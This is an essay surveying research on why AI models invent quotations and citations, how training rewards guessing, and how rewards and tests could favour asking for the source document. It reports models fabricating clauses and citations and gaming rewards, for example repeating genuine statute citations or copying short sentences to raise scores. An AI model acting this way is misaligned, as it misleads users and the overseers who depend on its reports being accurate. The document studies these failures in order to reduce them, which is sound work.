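The expected-value rule needs an estimate of p, and a model's estimate is often poor. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct. In Alrajeh's 2026 test of legal citations, the models' average confidence was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct ones.

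Using those scores as p would let through too many errors when the stakes are low and cause needless requests when they are high. For the curious user, the assistant should recite whenever p is above 0.79. At least 91 percent of the fabricated citations would pass, because they came with a score of 0.8 or more. For the court filing, p has to be above 0.97, so an assistant with an average score would ask even when it was right. Alrajeh tested only which article the models named, but reciting an article is harder, so there is little reason to expect better scores for recitation.

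The 2026 study of self-reported confidence found that confidence scores are somewhat informative but vary between equivalent prompts. A change from 0.96 to 0.98 would be enough to make an assistant recite a passage for a court filing instead of asking for it.

Misjudging p does the most harm when the stakes are moderate. Suppose a model estimates p at 0.9 when it is really 0.4, the highest accuracy any model reached when naming articles of the Saudi law in Alrajeh's test. When L is 10, the model asks anyway, so the mistake does no harm. When L is 0.5, it recites, which is worth 0.1, while asking would have been worth 0.68. When L is 2, it still recites, because it estimates the value of reciting at 0.7, but the true value is −0.8.

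Developers can reduce the problem by estimating p from facts about the document instead of from the model's stated confidence. If the document is private, p is close to zero. It should be lower for longer passages and for statutes that the legislature may have amended after the model's training data ended. Developers can also test how often a model recites each kind of document exactly and use those rates. They can't use average overlap scores, since a ROUGE-L score of 90 doesn't mean that p is 0.9.

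### Objections

The best models already recite common provisions well and are still improving, so assistants may need to ask for public texts less often. Under the rule, if p rises to 0.99, reciting is worth 0.89 even for a court filing, which is better than asking. An assistant without web access should recite the First Amendment. But the texts that models recite best are mostly the easiest to look up, so better memory helps least with those texts. It doesn't help at all with a private contract or an amendment passed after training ended.

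A harder objection is that adults can decide for themselves whether to rely on a guess. A programmer who says "just tell me what you remember" knows that the answer may be wrong, and insisting on the document would be patronizing. This seems right when a mistake would harm only the user, and only slightly. The assistant should then answer without putting remembered wording in quotation marks, and point to the details it is least sure of.

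The argument is weaker when the stakes are high, because a label helps only if people act on it. In the court filing example, a labelled guess is as good as asking only if the label prevents about 78 percent of the harm from wrong recitations, which is a lot to expect when the lawyer has a deadline in an hour. The lawyer also can't accept the risk on behalf of the client or the court.

Labeling a guess about clause 14.2 as uncertain doesn't make it useful. "I think it says 30 days" suggests that the model has seen the contract and remembers it imperfectly, when in fact it has never seen it. A manager who understood that would have no reason to want the guess.

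A rule that depends on p can be useful even if models can't estimate p well, because many decisions don't need a good estimate. The assistant should ask for the contract at any plausible value of p, and it should look up a freely available statute whether its memory is good or bad. The difficult cases are public texts that the assistant can't fetch and that matter moderately to the user, such as an older standard that a builder wants to quote in an email to a client. For those, the assistant can give the gist and invite the user to paste in the relevant text, so it doesn't have to rely on its own confidence.

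## Why do assistants invent text they do not have?

An assistant without the manager's contract has nothing to base clause 14.2 on and should ask for the document, but models often invent the text instead. There are three main explanations, and each suggests a different fix.

The model may be unable to detect when its recall is inexact. If so, telling it not to guess would do little, because it would not detect that it was guessing.

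Alternatively, the model may have some signal that it is guessing but answer anyway, because training and grading reward giving an answer over admitting that it doesn't have the text. In that case, developers would need to change what they reward.

Or the model may be following an instruction. The manager asked for the exact words of a clause, and a paragraph that looks like a clause is the most literal response. If so, a different instruction might be enough to stop the model from inventing text.

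### Why guessing scores well

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case against how language models are currently graded. It first explains where false statements come from, then why later training doesn't remove them.

False statements begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but a stranger's birthday does not. A model that never saw the birthday has still learned that a date comes next, so it produces a date. This would happen even if the training data contained no errors.

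The proof compares a model's error rate when generating statements with its error rate when sorting them into true and false. Suppose the model has to sort a mixture of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods of the same form. If there are many more ways to be wrong than right, a pretrained model's rate of generating false statements will be at least about twice its error rate at sorting. A model with no information about a fact can only guess when sorting, so its error rate will be near one half, and nearly everything it generates about that fact will be false.

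A model's errors also depend on how often facts appear in its training data. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a standard estimate of how much is missing entirely. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The manager's contract does not appear in the data at all, so the model cannot have learned its terms.

Even so, a finished assistant doesn't have to fabricate. For example, a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Developers also try to reduce false statements in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are graded works against this effort.

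Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Saying "I don't know" or asking for the document earns zero, so a guess scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, nine of which use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

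The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer gains one point, "I don't know" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95 percent likely to be right should answer, because it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. At 80 percent, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should not answer. A model with a 55 percent chance of reciting a 60-token clause exactly would average 0.55 points under ordinary grading, but about −3.5 with the penalty.

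Penalizing wrong answers can change which of two models ranks higher. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns of the table show their results under the scoring rules, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 9 |
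|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −670.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −171.2 |

Without a penalty, o4-mini looks better, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Ordinary grading can also discourage improvements. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28 to 9 percent. It also lowered right answers from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

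We can tell from the argument which behaviour scores best on a test, but not how any company trains its models. Training experiments partly fill this gap, since *TruthRL* (2025) and *KARL* (2026) both found that rewarding only right answers nearly eliminated abstention. However, GPT-5 mini left 63 percent of the questions unanswered, so a developer can produce a model that often abstains despite the benchmarks.

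### Fake citations before and after post-training

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of this incentive in models at successive stages of training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a metric while doing worse at what the metric is meant to measure. Fake citations would fit this definition because they make an answer look well supported to anyone who doesn't check them. Naboulsi preregistered the study, recording the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any answers.

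The study used 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. A third called for citations to well-known works, a third for citations to obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. The main analysis covered three open-weight models at four stages: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), after preference training (training on which of two answers is better), and at final release.

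For the obscure works, an estimated 4.8 percent of answers contained a fabricated citation before post-training and 56.7 percent did after it. When Naboulsi added three more models, the figures were 8.1 and 44.8 percent.

The pretrained models rarely cited anything, so their low rates are not evidence that they were careful. The pretrained version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5 percent of its answers, compared with 76 percent for the released version.

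Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. At that stage a model imitates example answers instead of earning a score, so rewards alone don't easily explain the rise. A model trained on answers full of citations could learn to supply citations whether or not it remembers any real ones.

The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Asking post-trained models for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34 to 74 percent. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. About 45 percent of those answers had fabricated citations, 28 points fewer than with the request for citations, so length explains only part of the increase.

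The gap was only 13 points under the original analysis plan, which accepted any citation that a database check had marked as real. When Naboulsi checked 20 of those citations by hand, eight were fabricated, so the larger figure is probably more accurate.

In the three original pretrained models, asking for citations reduced fabrication from 9 percent to less than 1 percent, mostly because the models stopped citing. A fourth pretrained model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like the post-trained ones, and its fabrication rate rose from 48 to 72 percent. Naboulsi could not explain why.

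The main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi had expected post-training to raise fabrication most for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Across the original 12 versions, fabrication rose about as steeply for obscure works as for well-known ones. Across all 15, it rose slightly less steeply for the obscure works. The second result is more informative because the larger analysis had an 83 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, compared with 73 percent for the smaller one.

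A further test supports the idea that careless grading could encourage fake citations. Naboulsi built a program that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, such as their number. It scored a released model's answer above its pretrained version's 86 percent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52 percent, close to chance. A reward like this would favour answers with more citations, whether or not the citations were real.

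Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The study compared finished models without changing the reward during training, and instruction-following could explain the same results. A model that always complies with a request for sources will invent some if it can't remember enough real ones, even if training never rewarded fakes.

The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI judge checked most of the citations. In a hand-checked sample, about 80 percent of the citations it labeled fabricated actually were. The study tested no closed models, but other research shows that they have the same problem. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models identical prompts and found fabrication rates from 11 percent for GPT-5 mini to 57 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large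 Language Models* (2026), five models released that year still fabricated 35 percent of references when they had no web search.

### Why a citation is not a quotation

Citations and quotations both have a familiar form that a model can fill with plausible details, so results about one are some guide to the other. But a model asked for two sources can choose which to cite, so if it can't remember an obscure paper, it can cite a famous one. A model asked to quote clause 14.2 can't substitute text it remembers better, because the clause has only one correct wording.

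A small error can also matter less in a citation than in a quotation. Naboulsi counted a citation with the wrong year as real if the work existed, because a reader could still find it. A quoted contract clause with the wrong number of days misstates the contract, and the error may be harder to spot than a paper that doesn't exist.

A real citation can accompany a false quotation. Renfer, the government lawyer in North Carolina, cited a real decision for phrases that appear nowhere in it. Naboulsi planned to label and count real works that don't support the claims attached to them, but the AI judge never used the label, so the results don't cover this kind of error.

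These differences mostly suggest that exact wording is harder to get right than a citation. They don't show that models will invent wording more often, because a model may be better at detecting that a contract is missing than that it can't recall a paper.

### What one added instruction can do

*When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot study by Mohammadi (November 2026), tested whether an instruction could stop models from filling gaps. Mohammadi gave two models short reference texts and asked questions with three parts, some of which the texts did not cover.

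In one case, a visa applicant asks whether the UK's health surcharge is compulsory, whether healthcare is free after paying it, and whether this covers the family. One version of the reference text says that the applicant must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but leaves out what the payment buys. A model might easily add that healthcare is free for the whole family.

With no instruction about how to use the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71 percent of the parts that the text didn't cover (140 of 196). Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the text and to say when it didn't cover something. Haiku's rate fell to zero, and it still answered all the parts that the text did cover. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, went from 90 to 6 percent but left 7 percent of the covered parts unanswered.

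Haiku was therefore able to stay within the text, but by default it usually didn't. The manager's request may be similar, because the assistant can check whether its context contains a contract. A company that builds an assistant could tell it to quote only from text in its context and to ask for the document if it isn't there.

Such an instruction would not guarantee accurate wording. Most of the remaining errors overstated the text. One answer turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no", and another turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a fixed requirement.

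The study used only 30 cases, all written by Mohammadi, and two models, neither among the strongest. Mohammadi was also the only person to check the scoring by hand. Haiku judged the answers, including its own. When Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, judged the same answers, Haiku's rate was 85 percent without the instruction and 2 percent with it. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the choice of judge can't explain such a large drop. The study doesn't show whether the instruction would work when a user insists on the exact words, because Mohammadi didn't ask the models for quotations.

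### Weighing the explanations

Models can partly tell when they are likely to be wrong. In another test, Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to always make its best guess because wrong answers carried no penalty. The share of questions it left unanswered fell from 63 to 1.5 percent, but the share it answered correctly rose only from 16 to 22 percent.

A change of instructions was enough to make GPT-5 mini answer questions it had abstained from by default. Only about 9 percent of these extra answers were right, compared with 43 percent of its default answers, so it had mostly been abstaining where it would have been wrong.

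Models are still far too confident. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how wrong answers would be scored. All four correctly abstained more often when the penalty was higher. But at the equivalent of a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, fewer than 90 percent of the answers each model gave were right, so all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

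Models may also contain useful information that doesn't affect their answers. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of one small model as it processed its own citations. Given a real citation and a fabricated one, the classifier correctly identified the fake about 89 percent of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the citations. The model's internal activity therefore contained a signal of fabrication, but this doesn't show that the model could use it to decide when to abstain.

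How much this matters depends on the document. With the manager's contract, the assistant only needs to check whether it has the contract, not judge its memory. Mohammadi's results suggest that models can make a similar check when told to, so the assistant probably invents clause 14.2 because of its default behaviour.

A recently amended statute is a harder case, because nothing in the context shows that the remembered wording is out of date. In the tests by Prior and colleagues and by Alrajeh, models often answered wrongly even though the prompt allowed them to abstain. Instructing a model not to guess does little to prevent confident errors.

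The effect of rewards is harder to separate from that of instruction-following, partly because developers reward models for following instructions. The prompt experiments show that instructions can sharply increase or reduce fabrication without further training. *TruthRL* and *KARL* show that rewards change how often a model abstains. Training could set an assistant's default behaviour, which instructions then shift.

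Researchers could test why assistants invent exact wording by training copies of one model with different rewards and asking each copy for a clause it has never seen. They could then repeat the request with an instruction to quote only from supplied text. If the copies behaved differently without the instruction but alike with it, developers could prevent most of these fabrications by adding the instruction to their products. If the differences remained, developers would also need to change the training.

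## How could training reward asking for the source?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies to a request, and a program, a person or another model scores each one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. If only right answers earn points, the model scores better by guessing than by asking for the source, so a developer who wants it to ask has to give points for asking too.

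The difficulty is rewarding only useful requests for the source. For example, asking a manager for clause 14.2 of a contract should score well when the contract is missing and badly when the manager has already attached it. No published method appears to train a model to ask for a document and then quote it exactly. The closest methods train models to ask for a missing number, question detail or part of a bug report.

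### Ask early, then solve the problem

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, trained four small Qwen models on mathematics problems. Half the problems lacked a sentence containing a number, and an automated check confirmed that they were unsolvable without it. For these problems, the model was supposed to write "insufficient information" instead of an answer. If it did, the training program supplied the missing sentence and the model tried to solve the problem. If it guessed, the model was told that the attempt had failed and could try again, up to four turns in all.

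The reward for an incomplete problem had two parts, one for asking early and one for a right final answer. If both basic rewards are 1, the total is 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7s, where n is the number of turns before the model asked, and s is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. A model that asked at once and then solved the problem would score 1. One that guessed first, then asked and solved it, would score 0.85. On a complete problem, the model earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 2 for a needless request.

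Each cell below gives two percentages for the incomplete problems in GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions: how often the model detected that something was missing, and how often it eventually solved the problem.

| Model | Untrained | Told that information may be missing | Trained on example answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 / 1.8 | 45.7 / 21.0 | 64.6 / 31.6 | 90.8 / 61.6 |
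| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0 / 20.6 | 81.5 / 54.9 | 90.3 / 62.7 | 88.0 / 73.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2 / 16.0 | 79.2 / 44.6 | 82.4 / 48.4 | 84.6 / 52.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6 / 41.3 | 88.9 / 66.7 | 92.8 / 63.6 | 96.5 / 72.8 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best final results for every model, and it didn't make the models ask all the time. On an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, at least 96 percent of the requests from the two Qwen2.5 models were justified. The smaller model's score on ordinary GSM8K problems also rose from 52.0 to 69.7 percent.

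The penalty for needless requests was large, though. Under the formula, a model that always solves complete problems should guess first unless it is more than 93 percent sure that something is missing, because a wrong guess loses it only 0.15 points and it then gets a second attempt. An assistant that invents clause 14.2 may not get a second attempt, because the manager may not notice the error.

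The models also never had to say what they needed. "Insufficient information" was enough, because the program had a record of which sentence it had removed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real users may refuse, be unsure or supply only part of what is missing. A source request has to name the document and the passage, and this reward doesn't teach models to name either.

### Score the question by what the reply adds

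Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, do reward the content of a question. Their method, CIGAsk, compares how likely a model finds the correct answer with and without the user's reply. If y is the correct answer, the gain from a question is:

log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without it)

For example, a reply that raises the probability of the right answer from 10 to 40 percent has a gain of the natural log of 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so this question would earn about 0.42 points. A copy of the model that doesn't change during training computes the probabilities. Results were much worse when the model being trained scored its own questions.

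The gain measures how good the model's question is, but a model that never asks gets no gain. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 points for asking when the user's question is ambiguous and subtracts 0.3 for not asking. It also subtracts 0.3 for asking when the user's question is clear.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to play the user. GPT-4o was given the user's intended meaning. The main test, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial tables. One question is about "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table covers both 2018 and 2019. A model prompted to ask questions replied, "Could you provide more context?", got no useful information and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure, 73,260.

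The table compares the 7-billion-parameter versions. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose between asking and answering | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
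| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Only about 16 percent of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, so if the model asks for clarification on 26 percent of the clear ones, roughly six in ten of its requests would be needless. The same training worked better on another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked on 81.3 percent of ambiguous questions and 3.1 percent of clear ones. At those rates, only about one request in six would be needless.

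CIGAsk's formula would suit requests for exact wording well. A model that has never seen clause 14.2 gives its exact wording almost no probability, so pasting in the clause produces a large gain. But if a model already has a 95 percent chance of reciting the First Amendment correctly, pasting it in can add at most log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. The gain is also close to zero when the clause is already in the context. The formula would therefore reward needless requests very little, without anyone having to label them. Nobody has tried it on quotations, and the limit of 2 would probably have to change, because even a partly useful reply to a request for a long clause could reach it.

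### Ask for what the user can supply

A tenant may know a lease exists but not have a copy. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found a similar problem with questions about software bug reports. They removed information from 500 real reports and had a coding model try to fix the bugs. Across 700 of the resulting incomplete reports, the model's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent.

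They first estimated which kinds of missing information mattered most. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure came first, although the ranking was uncertain. They then trained CLARITI, a version of Qwen3-8B that writes questions before the coding model starts. Its reward is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions whose answers are not already in the incomplete report.
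- **Diversity:** the share of questions that are not generic or repetitive.
- **Answerability:** the share of questions that the full report answers.
- **Relevance:** how important the requested kinds of information are, on average.

Scoring follows this order, and a set of questions that fails one stage gets no credit for the later ones. Otherwise a model could score well on answerability by asking for facts it already had. Without the first score, a model told that a build failed with exit code 1 might ask which exit code the build returned.

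The coding model fixed 22.4 percent of 250 bugs when given incomplete reports without questions, and 41.6 percent when given the full reports. Adding GPT-5's questions to the incomplete reports raised success to 35.6 percent, using 5.1 questions per report. CLARITI's questions raised it to 36.8 percent, using 3.0 per report. The difference in success is only three bugs, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions.

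Removing answerability from the reward was especially harmful, lowering the success rate to 24.4 percent, barely better than asking nothing. Even with the complete reward, many questions could not be answered from the full report, and the average answerability score was 0.373.

An answerability score would favour asking the manager for the signed contract over asking a self-employed electrician for a standard that costs money. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues assumed that users know exactly what the full report contains. A training program for source requests would need some users who have the document, some who could get it tomorrow and some who can't get it at all.

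### A reward for exact statutes

The nearest existing reward for exact wording comes from *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, in which Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to apply Chinese law. One of their rewards is the share of statute recitations in the model's reasoning that are genuine. A recitation is genuine if its text appears word for word in the official provision and the law's name and number are right.

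The model learned to exploit this. With the reward always on, its average score rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but its score for applying the right statutes barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. It had started repeating statute citations, going from about three per answer to more than 12 on average and mentioning each correct and relevant statute nearly five times. An answer that cites one genuine statute and one false one scores 0.5, but repeating the genuine one nine times raises the score to 0.9 without removing the false one.

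Hu and colleagues reduced the problem by switching the reward off once it stopped improving results on separate test questions. The average then fell to 4.27 citations, and the score for applying statutes rose to 0.681.

This reward would not train a model to ask for the source. An answer that cites nothing scores zero, the same as one whose citations are all false, so asking for the text scores no better than inventing it. The word-for-word test also accepts partial quotations. "The Customer may terminate this Agreement on 60 days' written notice" would pass as a quotation of clause 14.2, even though it leaves out the exception.

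*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) covers models that do have documents, and rewards correct answers, correct citations, and refusals when the documents don't contain the answer. Unlike a refusal, which ends the exchange, a request for the source should lead to a quotation.

### An illustrative design

A reward for source requests could combine parts of these methods. The design below is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

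1. Take a set of contracts and change some of the numbers and exceptions, so that the model can't have memorised the wording.
2. Attach the contract in some conversations and withhold it in others.
3. Have another model play the user. It pastes in the clause only if the assistant asks for that clause or the contract, and in some conversations it has no copy.
4. Have a program compare the final quotation with the whole clause, character by character.

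The assistant earns 1 point for an exact quotation, loses 3 for an altered one, and loses 0.2 for each request for the source. Giving no quotation scores zero. The table shows how this scoring works for clause 14.2.

| Situation | What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Contract missing, user has it | Asks once and quotes exactly | 0.8 |
| Contract missing, user has it | Asks vaguely, asks again and quotes exactly | 0.6 |
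| Contract missing, user has it | Invents the clause | −3 |
| Contract missing, user has it | Asks, then misquotes the pasted clause | −3.2 |
| Contract missing, user has no copy | Asks, then describes notice clauses in general | −0.2 |
| Contract attached | Quotes exactly | 1 |
| Contract attached | Asks anyway, then quotes exactly | 0.8 |

Let p again be the chance that a recitation is exact, and q the chance that the user supplies the text. The average reward for reciting is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. The average reward for asking is q − 0.2, if the assistant copies perfectly and quotes nothing when the user has no copy. Reciting therefore has the higher average reward only when p is greater than (q + 2.8)/4.

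If the user always supplies the text, reciting is better than asking only when p exceeds 0.95. If the user supplies it half the time, the threshold falls to 0.825 because asking is less likely to work. If the assistant can still recite when the user has no copy, it has more reason to ask first, and the second threshold rises from 0.825 to 0.9.

The reward also encourages careful copying. If the user always supplies the text but the assistant copies it exactly only 80 percent of the time, asking is worth nothing.

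A fixed penalty of 3 is the same for a quiz question and a court filing, so the developer could state the intended use in the request and vary the penalty to match.

The zero for giving no quotation is crude too, because a useful gist answer and a bare refusal get the same score. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale for mathematics and logic problems with missing information. Asking for the information earns 1 point, giving a formula that leaves the missing value open earns 0.6, and abstaining earns 0.3. Answering on a stated assumption loses 0.3, and silently inventing the value loses 1. Reciting clause 14.2 with a disclaimer would resemble answering on a stated assumption, which scores higher than silent invention but lower than abstaining.

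After training on this scale, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 for its handling of incomplete problems. It scored 48.7 after training that rewarded right answers to complete problems and "I don't know" on incomplete ones, and 8.7 after training that rewarded only right answers. The model had scored 22.8 before any reinforcement learning, so rewarding only right answers made it worse. The finer scale's small advantage over the simpler reward is not strong evidence that it works better, because the test used the same categories as that scale. Tong and colleagues also found that abstaining appeared early in training, while asking increased more slowly.

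Training can only reinforce requests that the model makes, so it can't teach the model to ask for the source if every attempt recites the clause. Li and colleagues began by fine-tuning on about 1,300 example conversations that included questions, and a developer could start the same way, using examples of good source requests.

### How the reward could fail

The model could learn to ask every time, because a request loses only 0.2 points and a wrong quotation loses 3. The remedy is to include many conversations in which asking is needless and deduct points for asking in them. This has worked in tests on mathematics and short questions, although CIGAsk's results show that the rate of needless requests can still vary a lot between models. The share of incomplete tasks is also a compromise. Tong and colleagues tried 10, 30 and 50 percent, and the highest share produced the best handling of incomplete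 problems but weaker ordinary problem-solving.

An assistant could also collect points by making vague requests. If the simulated user replies to "Could you tell me more?" by pasting in everything, the assistant has no reason to name the clause it needs. *InfoPO* (2026) raises this concern about rewards based on information gain and checks for it by separating targeted questions from generic ones. In CIGAsk, the simulated user pushes back on vague questions. The simulated user with the contract should do the same and ask, "Which clause?"

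**Asking for text already in the context** is rare in today's models because they seldom ask anything. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, most models almost never asked about an unambiguous question once they had some context. Training could make these unnecessary requests more common. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that after its first round of training, their model often asked about details already in the bug report, and that the non-redundancy score reduced this. They did not report a separate test without that score. When a model asks for a contract clause, a program could search the context for it before scoring the request. Some of the training conversations should have the contract attached many messages earlier.

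An assistant might also learn to ask instead of doing hard work. Suppose it already has a 200-page contract and needs to quote one clause. If it would misquote the clause one time in ten, quoting scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, while asking the manager to paste the clause scores 0.8 after the 0.2-point penalty. Raising the penalty to 0.5 whenever the text is already available would fix this case, because asking would then score only 0.5. Qiu and colleagues have some evidence that asking need not replace effort, since their models got better at complete problems. But those problems were short, and no study has tested the higher penalty on long files or on public texts that the assistant could look up.

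Training may also tailor the model to the habits of a simulated user. It might learn phrases that get another model to provide a contract but annoy a person. The results depend on how good the simulation is, too. When Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-4o as the simulated user, the trained assistant asked for clarification on only 46 percent of ambiguous questions, down from 87 percent. They checked eight conversations by hand, and the small model's reply matched the user's meaning in only one.

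Varying the simulated users should help. When Qiu and colleagues tested their models with replies full of irrelevant remarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 13 percent before training to 47 percent after. The assistant would still need to be tested with real people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant that asks about a picture before an image generator draws it. They trained it on simulated users with different amounts of patience, then ran 456 sessions with 76 people. The trained assistant helped people match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. That is encouraging, but users can answer a question about a picture more easily than they can find a signed contract.

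Finally, **a grader may prefer an answer that looks complete**. A clause in quotation marks looks more finished than a request to see the contract. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for appearances, namely citations, legal jargon and length, then gave it yes-or-no legal questions. The share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 11 percent, and accuracy fell from 50 to 7 percent. This was partly because the replies grew until they hit a length limit, which cut off the answer at the end.

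Model graders can also reward needless questions. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained to score well with a small judge model produced overly long replies and unnecessary clarifying questions. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to exploit as a judge, but the researchers did not use it in training because of its cost and usage limits.

Checking the quotation with a program avoids most of this, provided the check covers the whole clause. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) rewarded models for making statements that their sources support. One model learned to copy sentences and cut its answers from 74 words to 14, and its accuracy fell from 45.5 to 27.6 percent. The manager does want clause 14.2 copied, but all of it rather than just the easiest half. Counting each clause once would also prevent the repetition that Hu and colleagues saw. These fixes follow from how the rewards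 failed, but nobody has tested them on source requests. A gist answer would still need a human or model grader because it has no single correct wording.

### Training or an instruction?

A company can add a sentence to its system prompt in a minute: "Quote only from text in this conversation, and ask for the document if it is missing." Training an assistant to do this takes more data, equipment and testing. Training the 7-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk took about 22 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and a leading model would need far more computing power.

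Training usually works better than prompting in direct comparisons. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, found that seven models asked a question on fewer than 11 percent of requests that lacked important information, and larger models did not clearly do better. They then compared prompting a model to ask questions with training it on a reward that added points for each missing detail recovered and subtracted points for each turn. The trained version of Qwen3.5-27B asked on more than 88 percent of vague requests and beat the prompted version on every measure, without asking too much when requests were complete.

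Prompting has had mixed results, however. The prompted model in the CIGAsk study asked more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, which is worse than choosing at random. But in the mathematics study, telling Qwen3-1.7B that information might be missing raised its detection rate from 53 to 89 percent, and training added only eight more points. In Mohammadi's pilot study, one instruction stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from making unsupported claims about what its reference text left out.

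Most of the trained models in these studies are small. Stronger models generally follow instructions better, so the comparisons may exaggerate how much a leading assistant would gain from training. Most of the comparisons also involve vague questions, where the model has to work out that something is missing. This is harder than checking whether a contract is attached.

An instruction helps less with a statute the assistant only partly remembers. If the company bans quoting from memory, the assistant will ask for the source even for texts it knows well, such as the First Amendment. If the company allows quoting when the assistant is sure, the rule depends on the assistant's confidence, which is often misplaced. Training could in principle do better, by letting the model learn from thousands of checked recitations which kinds of text it gets wrong.

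A company that uses someone else's model can often change its behavior only by writing instructions. One advantage of this is that the company knows whether its product can search the web or open the user's files. A model trained to ask for the source in conversations without a search tool might keep asking when it has one, and an instruction to search first would be the quickest fix.

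## How can the behaviour be measured?

A test of whether an assistant asks for missing documents when it should has to count both invented wording and needless requests, since an assistant that always asked would never invent a clause but would be tiresome to use. No published test seems to measure both for cases where the user wants exact wording. The closest ones leave something out of the prompt and check whether the model makes it up.

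### Tests with something missing

The closest test of this behaviour is a missing-context test, in which a prompt refers to a file or text that the user never supplied. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes 500 such prompts. Some contain a template with an unfilled blank, some name an attachment that isn't there, and some mention an earlier conversation that never happened. Another 500 prompts tell the model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it the tools to do so.

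The April document shows the scores only in a chart. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the document, the chart shows that Mythos Preview avoided fabrication on 93.8 percent of the missing-context prompts. The text accompanying the chart supports this reading, since it says that Mythos Preview hallucinated least. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also gives Mythos Preview's score as 94 percent without fabrication. The chart's caption, however, calls the figures hallucination rates, which would make Mythos Preview the worst model shown.

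| Model | No fabrication when a file or text is missing | No fabrication when a tool is missing |
|---|---|---|
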